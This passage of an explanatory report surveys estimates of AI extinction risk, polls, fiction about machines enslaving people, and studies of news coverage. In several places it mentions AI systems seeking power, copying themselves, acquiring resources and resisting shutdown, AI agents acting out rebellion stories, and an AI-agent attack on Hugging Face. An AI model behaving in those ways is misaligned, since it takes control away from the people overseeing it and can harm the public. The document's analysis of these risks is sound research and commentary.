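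Critics think worried people are more likely to take part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 round and declined to answer. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many people declined for the same reason, the published numbers are too high.

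Other biases could make the estimates too low. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys, so their staff are probably underrepresented. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. But people may have joined those companies because they already expected AI to become very powerful, so surveying more of them would not necessarily make the estimates more accurate.

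The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the extinction question to different respondents, and the share who answered 10 per cent or more ranged from 41 to 51 per cent. When they asked about "extremely bad" outcomes in general, the share was 38 per cent. The highest figures came from a version that named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. Naming a cause probably made the outcome seem more likely, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did with the forecasters in 1982. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by saying that the different versions produce similar answers. That defence is reasonable for judging the general level of concern, but less so for quoting an exact percentage.

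Predictions about timing show a larger effect. In December 2024 the researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, their date was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

Most importantly, the main question combines extinction and disempowerment in one probability, so the published figure can't be separated into the two afterwards. A researcher who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and a separate 9 per cent chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, should answer 10 per cent. A headline that reports this as a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity overstates the researcher's estimate of extinction tenfold.

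"Catastrophic" can mean much less than either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. The experts thought that if people carried on as usual, 18 of these risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Examples of such outcomes were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people.

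When researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, takes this as a sign that they are not very worried about it. But a person can believe in a 10 per cent chance of disaster some day and still mention misinformation first, because it is happening now. The respondents to AI Impacts in 2024 had similar priorities when they considered the next thirty years. 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

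The most recent survey of researchers is much smaller. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published papers on AI, 44 per cent of them in Europe. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Asked to name the biggest AI risk of the next ten years, 38 per cent chose misuse by people, 28 per cent effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20 per cent misalignment.

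These 103 authors chose to take part, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, with 39 per cent wanting it slower and 16 per cent wanting a temporary halt. AI Impacts' larger sample had split evenly in December 2024, with 34 per cent preferring faster global progress and 34 per cent slower. Opinion may have shifted, since so much happened in between, but the difference could also come from the different sample and question.

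### Why months of debate changed so little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought superforecasters and specialists together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For about four months they estimated the risks to humanity up to 2100, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. In *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain infer from these figures that the threat is low, though few people would call 3 per cent, or about one in 33, a low chance of human extinction.

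The two groups ended nearly as far apart as they had started, which can happen even when both respond sensibly to the same arguments. Suppose everybody agrees that an argument doubles the odds of extinction. Someone who started at 0.38 per cent moves to about 0.76 per cent, and someone who started at 3 per cent moves to about 5.8 per cent, which is still almost eight times as high. To close the gap, they would have to agree on where to start. Superforecasters tend to begin with how often similar things have happened, and humanity has survived every new technology so far. AI experts are more inclined to think that a machine smarter than people has no precedent.

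The institute looked for the cause in a smaller study, published in 2024, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, the two groups understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. They also broadly agreed about what would happen by 2030, so near-term events could settle only a little of the dispute. One of the most useful tests they found was whether an organisation such as METR would show before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about 5 per cent.

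When the sceptics considered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, their estimate rose to 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the worried group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do severe harm and whether it would go as far as extinction.

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk somewhat less, though their error about a mathematics competition does not show that the estimate is wrong.

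The Forecasting Research Institute collected newer estimates from a different panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The panel's experts gave separate answers for a future in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

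| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
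| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

The figures in the last column are for different outcomes, so they don't show a trend. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. The panel also gave two figures, 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who thought rapid progress 20 per cent likely and slow progress 80 per cent likely would get an overall risk of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent.

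An earlier report presented 23 per cent as the same panel's probability of rapid progress by 2030. A critic pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later call the rapid scenario the closest match, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording.

Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and members of the public gave 35 per cent.

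### Personal estimates and the 2023 statement

Well-known people's estimates of p(doom) get more attention than surveys, although each is one person's opinion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk about 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic between 10 and 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of the danger, puts it well below the chance of a nuclear holocaust. Some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, so averaging their numbers would be meaningless.

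Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, has given an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. He also told CNN that anybody giving such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These remarks are consistent if he means that the danger is too large to ignore even though people don't understand it well enough to measure it.

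The BBC was asking about a figure from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. After a colleague resigned that month, Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was over 10 per cent "within the next decade", which means by about September 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticises such numbers as unscientific, also wrongly gave the deadline as 2030. If the danger were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would be about 4 per cent over the first four, so moving the deadline more than doubles the risk claimed for that period.

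Estimates also get repeated without their conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 per cent and gave no deadline.

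Irving was speaking in a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent, which he considers absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits its interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, many of the interviewees work on safety, and those with something to say were more willing to be filmed.

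The most influential expression of expert concern is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It urged the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no estimate of that risk. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. People sometimes confuse it with an open letter from March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and attracted nearly 34,000 signatures.

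Someone could sign the statement while believing the risk was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Together, the signatures and the surveys show that concern about extinction is widespread among people who know the subject, and that these people disagree seriously about the size of the risk. This evidence cannot establish the actual probability. Researchers know how AI systems work, but that does not make them experts on how governments would respond to a disaster or how a society collapses.

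### What the public thinks

From 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Hubinger's post, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,100 American adults for the news organisation Politico. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 17 per cent said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a substantial risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. The poll also found that 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted to continue it.

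Public First asked people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany similar questions. According to the Romanian news channel Digi24, more than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. Opinion did not divide much along party lines, except in the United States, where 44 per cent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause and 40 per cent opposed it. In the five countries and the United States, people were more likely to think that AI company employees sincerely believed their warnings than that they were marketing their products.

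CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted AI development to slow down but not to stop. This is consistent with the Politico poll, because someone who must choose between pausing and continuing may choose a pause but prefer a slowdown when that is an option.

Most Americans were worried about AI before the warnings of September 2026. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation.

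The rise from 53 to 63 per cent doesn't show how much opinion changed, because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still call the risk moderate, and so count as worried in 2026 but not in 2025. If only the 37 per cent who said "substantial" or "almost certain" are comparable to the earlier 53, concern fell. To measure how far opinion moved, a poll would have to repeat the same question with a similar sample.

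The order of questions can also change the result. In a 1948 American experiment, just over a third of people said the United States should let in communist reporters. The share rose to nearly three quarters when pollsters first asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, because refusing would have seemed unfair. An AI poll that begins with hacking incidents might similarly get gloomier answers about extinction than one that begins with medical research.

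The format of the answer also affects people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was a few per cent when they answered in percentages, but below one in a million when they were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples of very rare events. Many people seem to have no definite probability in mind before they are asked, so their answers are better evidence of unease than of a forecast.

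Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, told Politico that the results of its survey fitted the classic pattern of a technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories but not yet felt the benefits. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. He expects their fear to fade as they use it more. That may happen, but in the 2025 YouGov survey 85 per cent of chatbot users found them at least somewhat helpful, and more than half of all respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The two groups overlap, so some people found AI both useful and dangerous.

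## Enslaving machines in fiction and AI danger in the news

Most people knew dangerous thinking machines from films and novels long before they used an AI system. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) introduced that summer's incidents by recalling "one of the oldest plots in science fiction", in which humans lose control to computers. In a popular version, the machines keep people alive as slaves. An idea from fiction can come true, as trips to the Moon did, but stories can also lead people to expect the wrong kind of danger.

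### From Butler's letter to *The Matrix*

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter written under the name Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He applied Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery. Machines were improving much faster than animals or plants, so he expected them to overtake people, who would eventually find themselves "the inferior race".

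In the text reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, Butler imagines future machines that rule people and have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". People become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and Butler thinks they will probably be better off tame than wild. The machines treat them kindly because they need people to feed and repair them. Butler saw this servitude beginning in the workers who already spent their lives tending engines, and he ended by calling, at least half in jest, for the destruction of every machine.

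Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, a short historical note, summarises Butler's letter as a prediction that machines would enslave man. That is fair, though people in the letter become slaves by depending on machines more each year, not through an uprising. Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned machines for this reason.

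Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the robot uprising and the word "robot", which comes from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers from a substance like living tissue and sells them worldwide as slaves. A visitor pities them and persuades a scientist to make some of them more human, and these robots begin to hate their owners. One refuses to work and says he wants to be a master himself. The robots then kill every human except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

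Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, returned to Butler's idea on BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if machines could think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He spoke of control rather than slavery, and *Irony with a Point*, a study of his ideas about intelligent machines, explains that he was discussing whether building them would be sensible and had in mind intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

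The film *The Matrix* (1999) combines these elements. Machines have won a war against humanity and keep people unconscious in pods, using their bodies for energy while a simulated world occupies their minds. One of the machines' agents tells a prisoner that he hates the smell of humans.

Nguyen and Hekman's *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022) summarises a 2019 study of fiction and non-fiction in which Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal paired common hopes about AI with common fears. One pair was the hope of dominance and the fear of an uprising. This pair fits Čapek's factory well, since its owners wanted workers who could do any work and could not refuse it.

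### What "AI will enslave us" assumes

The claim that AI will enslave humanity usually depends on three doubtful assumptions: that machines would want to dominate people, would resent them as humans resent their oppressors, and would need their labour.

People compete for rank partly because doing so helped their ancestors get food and mates. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI has no such evolutionary history, so intelligence alone would not give it an urge to dominate. They are probably right, though developers could create something similar by rewarding a system for beating its rivals. Most people who warn of extinction expect AI to seek power even without such an urge, because power helps with almost any goal. Unlike a tyrant who enjoys ruling, a system that gathered power for some other purpose would have no reason to keep people obedient once they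 could no longer interfere.

Resentment requires a memory of bad treatment and the capacity to mind it. The main arguments that AI could cause human extinction also leave resentment out, because indifference would be enough. However, language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about robot rebellions. A model can easily write an angry speech for a mistreated robot, and an AI agent might conceivably act out that role in a situation resembling one of the stories. Any damage would be real even if the agent was imitating a grievance it did not feel.

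The need for labour is the weakest assumption. Take the human power stations in *The Matrix*. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules. Spread over 86,400 seconds, that is about 97 watts, nearly all of which leaves the body as heat. An engine running between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could turn at most 5.5 per cent of that heat into useful work:

1 − (293 ÷ 310) ≈ 0.055, or about 5 watts per person.

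That would power one small LED bulb. The machines would get far more energy by burning the food. A character also says the machines have a form of nuclear fusion, so they would hardly need the people.

Human work would be more useful to machines than body heat. Slave owners forced people to pick cotton because no machine could do it. AI systems would have a similar reason to enslave people while they depended on them to repair power lines and make chips, but people could also cut off the power during that time. Paying or deceiving people would probably be safer for the AI systems than enslaving them.

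Once robots could do everything, people's work might be worth less than the cost of their food and shelter. Suppose a robot can do an hour of human work for 50 pence. Ten hours of a person's work would then be worth at most £5. If food and shelter for that person cost £8 a day, keeping a slave would lose at least £3 a day. Something similar happened to horses, one of Butler's own examples. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers bought tractors and bred fewer horses, without hating the animals or forcing them to work harder. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, which may protect them for as long as those rights are enforced.

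One part of the enslavement image is realistic. People could permanently lose control of their future without dying out. A well-kept dog is fed, warm and often happy, but does not choose where it lives or whether it has puppies. If humanity were permanently in that position, it would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, even if nobody had been killed.

Rulers could also use AI to enslave people, a scenario that requires no assumptions about what machines want. Human rulers often want to dominate, resent their opponents and need workers. A dictatorship could use AI to read every message and track every worker, making escape or protest far harder than it was under earlier tyrants. This would be misuse, and it would not require superintelligence. Anyone who worries about enslavement therefore has more reason to worry about people who control AI than about AI systems that want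 slaves.

AI researchers often dislike the familiar stories. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained that Hollywood and science fiction distract the public from what AI can currently do. One said that vivid thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that doesn't make them the greatest risk. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make imagined agents seem more vivid, but says the size of this effect still needs testing.

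### What newspapers have written about AI

If stories about machines enslaving people determined how journalists write about AI, many newspaper articles would describe machines rebelling. Researchers can check this by content analysis, in which they ask the same questions about each article in a sample.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covers 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Most were from the *New York Times*. Three trained graduate students classified the articles by hand. The main topic was business and the economy in 143 articles, threat in 34, or about 9 per cent, and science fiction in 15. Half of the articles about threats also mentioned benefits.

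Of the articles, 53 per cent discussed at least one benefit of AI and 48 per cent at least one risk. Chuan and colleagues also rated how specific each discussion was, and found that journalists were fairly specific about misuse, lost jobs and privacy but vague about threats to human existence. So warnings of catastrophe were uncommon, and a reader who came across one would usually have learned little about how it might happen.

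Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort a much larger sample of 3,098 articles, published between January 2010 and May 2021 by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The program grouped articles that used similar words, and the researchers named the 14 resulting groups. The largest, with 691 articles, was "Robots in Culture", whose typical words included "robot", "fiction", "story" and "novel". This confirms that fiction had a large place in writing about AI, but articles about fiction, such as reviews of robot films, do not necessarily warn about robots.

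The study also searched the articles for four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyberattacks and false information. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one, most often bias, and the tone became more critical over the decade. Extinction was not on the list, so the study does not measure how often journalists wrote about it.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied more recent coverage from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They collected 31,252 English-language articles and used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to pick out the 12,385 that described harm from AI. They then used the model to sort the harms into seven categories. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a test set of 300 harms.

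In the United States and South Africa, the most common category was social, economic and environmental harm, such as growing inequality. In the other four countries, it was misuse by malicious people. The category that includes loss of control appeared in about a fifth of the American articles, but it also covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. In that category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, and right-leaning ones about mass harm or extinction. The researchers give examples of this difference but no counts, so the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages.

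These figures also leave out every article that described no harm, so they can't show whether news about AI is gloomy overall. The researchers could download only about 18 per cent of the articles they had found, partly because many were behind paywalls, and the articles they couldn't download may have been different.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), the most detailed study of the tone of AI coverage, examined 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, a quiet year for AI news. In 46 per cent of the articles, AI's benefits were presented as outweighing its costs, and in 37 per cent the costs outweighed the benefits. The cost that journalists mentioned most often, in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to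 humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass unemployment. Nine in ten were mainly about the present.

Vicsek and colleagues count comparisons of AI to electricity or fire as a typical form of hype. By that standard, Pichai's 2018 remark was promotion as well as a warning. Such grand language was rare in their sample and usually came in a sentence or two from someone with a stake in the product. Of the articles that quoted only people with such a stake, 71 per cent were mostly positive, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with one.

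Their sample ends five months before ChatGPT appeared, when the number of articles about AI shot up. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, journalists at all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but the typical message was that AI is unavoidable and its course uncertain. The university's summary describes the comparisons as a common theme but doesn't count them, so they may have appeared in only a small share of articles.

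On this evidence, dystopian stories did not dominate coverage of AI in large American newspapers before ChatGPT. The evidence for the years since is thinner, and no study here covers the autumn of 2026, when resignations and hacking incidents gave journalists much more reason to write about catastrophe.

### Headlines, pictures and whole articles

Vicsek and colleagues note that most studies of coverage after ChatGPT looked only at headlines or parts of articles, because there was so much to read. Some of those studies found more emphasis on danger than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated. Headlines and the articles below them may not change equally, and someone who scrolls past twenty headlines and reads one article will get a different impression of the news from a researcher who reads all twenty.

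An article's headline, picture and argument can differ in what they emphasize. In an August 2023 *Time* essay, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that people should discuss both catastrophic risks and the harm AI already does. The headline put doomsday first and present harms second. The picture, which showed a person's head inside a dark cloud labelled "AI", conveyed dread but none of the argument, so a reader who saw only the picture would not know that half the essay's point was about present harms.

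Pictures probably do more than articles to keep the image of Čapek's robots familiar. Software has no appearance of its own, so editors need something to illustrate stories about it, and a humanoid robot with glowing eyes is easy to recognise. The figures above don't measure how often editors choose one, so they would miss a newspaper that published sober articles for years but illustrated them with such robots.

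A topic's share of articles can also differ from its share of reading. Suppose a website publishes 100 articles about AI, and only five concern extinction. If each of those five is read 100,000 times and each of the others 5,000 times, the extinction stories account for 500,000 of 975,000 readings, or about 51 per cent. A content analysis would correctly find that such stories are rare, even though the website's readers could rightly say that they see them all the time.

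### Jacob Coxon's resignation post

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, in a post that reached more people than most newspapers do. He had spent three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger made the story much bigger by publicly agreeing and giving his estimate of more than 10 per cent.

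Axios reported more than 110 million views of the post that week. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune* on 10 September, gave more than 150 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen and can count the same person several times, so far fewer people will have read it. Still, the post reached well beyond the usual audience. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, heard about it in a group chat of reporters who do not write about technology, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take it seriously.

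Forlini attributes the response partly to timing. The attack on Hugging Face had recently given people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, and many Americans were already uneasy about jobs and data centres. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was expected to go public, which made it hard to accuse him of warning people for profit.

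A useful news report on the danger of AI would name a way AI could kill people, say what would have to be true for that to happen, and quote somebody who disagrees.

Axios described several mechanisms, including people using AI to design biological weapons and systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. It quoted Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment methods, in which case "most people could die". Axios reported the suspicion that Hubinger's post was fear marketing, but quoted no one who thinks the risk itself is small. It also mixed estimates of extinction with Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly".

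Forlini's commentary explained less about how AI might kill everyone, because it was mainly about Coxon's failure to explain it. She called his post vague and unproven, and complained that he had named no project to stop and proposed no law. She quoted two other journalists who agreed. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg said he had revealed no private information about either company. They objected to the quality of Coxon's post but did not dispute the danger, which Forlini called incredibly serious.

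The critics were asking for proof that the companies had been negligent. Such proof, for example an email in which a manager ignores a safety warning, would have been valuable, but it would not have shown that AI can cause extinction. To support that claim, Coxon would have needed to explain how AI could cause extinction and under what conditions, and he said himself that specific scenarios were hard to convey.

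The CNN report carried by Scripps News, also from 2026, did best on all three points. It set out what Nate Soares and Thomas Larsen think could happen and included Larsen's condition that people take no deliberate steps to prevent it. It also explained why Heidy Khlaaf and Eric Xing find the argument unscientific. A reader could work out from it where the two sides disagree. Three reports are too few to judge the press as a whole, but they show that journalists can cover claims about extinction without dismissing or simply repeating them.

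### *Nature* and the argument about "doomsday" talk

Since at least 2023, journalists and scientists had argued about whether to discuss extinction at all. That May, after Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They argued that focusing on imagined future risks did a disservice to people already harmed by biased or energy-intensive systems.

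In June 2023, the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial saying that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In the passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies AI's effects on society, the editorial argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objects that executives and engineers end up deciding who counts as an expert, while the people AI harms have little say.

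The editorial hardly examined whether the extinction argument was wrong. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complained that *Nature* had dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement". It also mocked the editorial's call to consult a more diverse group of people. That suggestion has some merit, because people who have lost a benefit or a job to a faulty program know things about it that its designers do not.

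Price and Connelly (2023) gave the fullest reply, in *Nature and the Machines*. Huw Price is a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly then directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about present and future dangers at once. Their more serious objection was that *Nature* had ignored a basic rule of safety, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

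Their example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail and recommended a delay, but managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers had put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at about 1 in 100.

Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in 10 million per flight, and they proposed this as a crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten the human species. The figure is hard to apply because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The limit could cover each new model, each year or the whole history of the technology, and these would be very different standards.

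In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a later version of the argument, Price adds that expert estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny, so the rule does not require people to worry about every imaginable disaster. *Nature*'s supporters could reply that the estimates are mostly guesses, but Price points out that decisions about risk always rely partly on rough expert judgement, since nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either.

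Price's rule is sound for deciding what to investigate, but it does not settle what to do next. He borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas the example of hospitals, which test many healthy people with chest pain so as not to miss a heart attack. Hospitals can do that because the test is cheap and harmless, but they do not operate on everyone with chest pain. Likewise, a small chance of extinction is a good reason to pay for research and inspections, but a ban on advanced AI would have large costs and so would need stronger evidence. *Nature* could have said that extinction was unlikely and still supported investigating the risk.

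### Whether doom talk serves AI companies

The charge that companies profit from frightening people combines several claims. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, so investors may want to own part of it. Rules written to prevent catastrophe may burden small companies more than large ones. And a politician who worries about superintelligence may pay less attention to a company's biased software or its water use.

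Companies do have such interests. Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as calculated marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Coxon gave up his shares, which suggests that he wasn't trying to profit from fear. The episode also led some politicians to demand more control of the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would hurt AI companies far more than an ordinary product rule. Some people at Anthropic may still have thought about publicity, but the political response suggests that fear would be a risky way to seek it.

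Vicsek and colleagues' findings also count somewhat against the charge. In 2021 and 2022, people with a stake in an AI product were mostly optimistic in the articles that quoted them. Critical articles more often quoted politicians, activists and former employees. Companies may have changed their approach since then, but in that period promises were a more common form of promotion than threats.

Magalhães instead accuses journalists of serving large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and thinks they should have quoted more people who want to resist it. This is a stronger criticism of ordinary coverage, because optimistic and terrifying articles can both assume that nothing can stop AI. Readers who believe AI is unstoppable have little reason to ask whether a school or hospital should buy it.

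A warning may be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit when people fear fire, but house fires are a real danger. Price says that decision-makers should ignore attacks on people's motives unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. With AI they sometimes do, because a company knows things about its models that outsiders cannot check. The best response is to demand the evidence, as Forlini did, rather than treat the motive as a refutation.

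### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

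Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI threatening humanity, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences between groups would come from the subject rather than the style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

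Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

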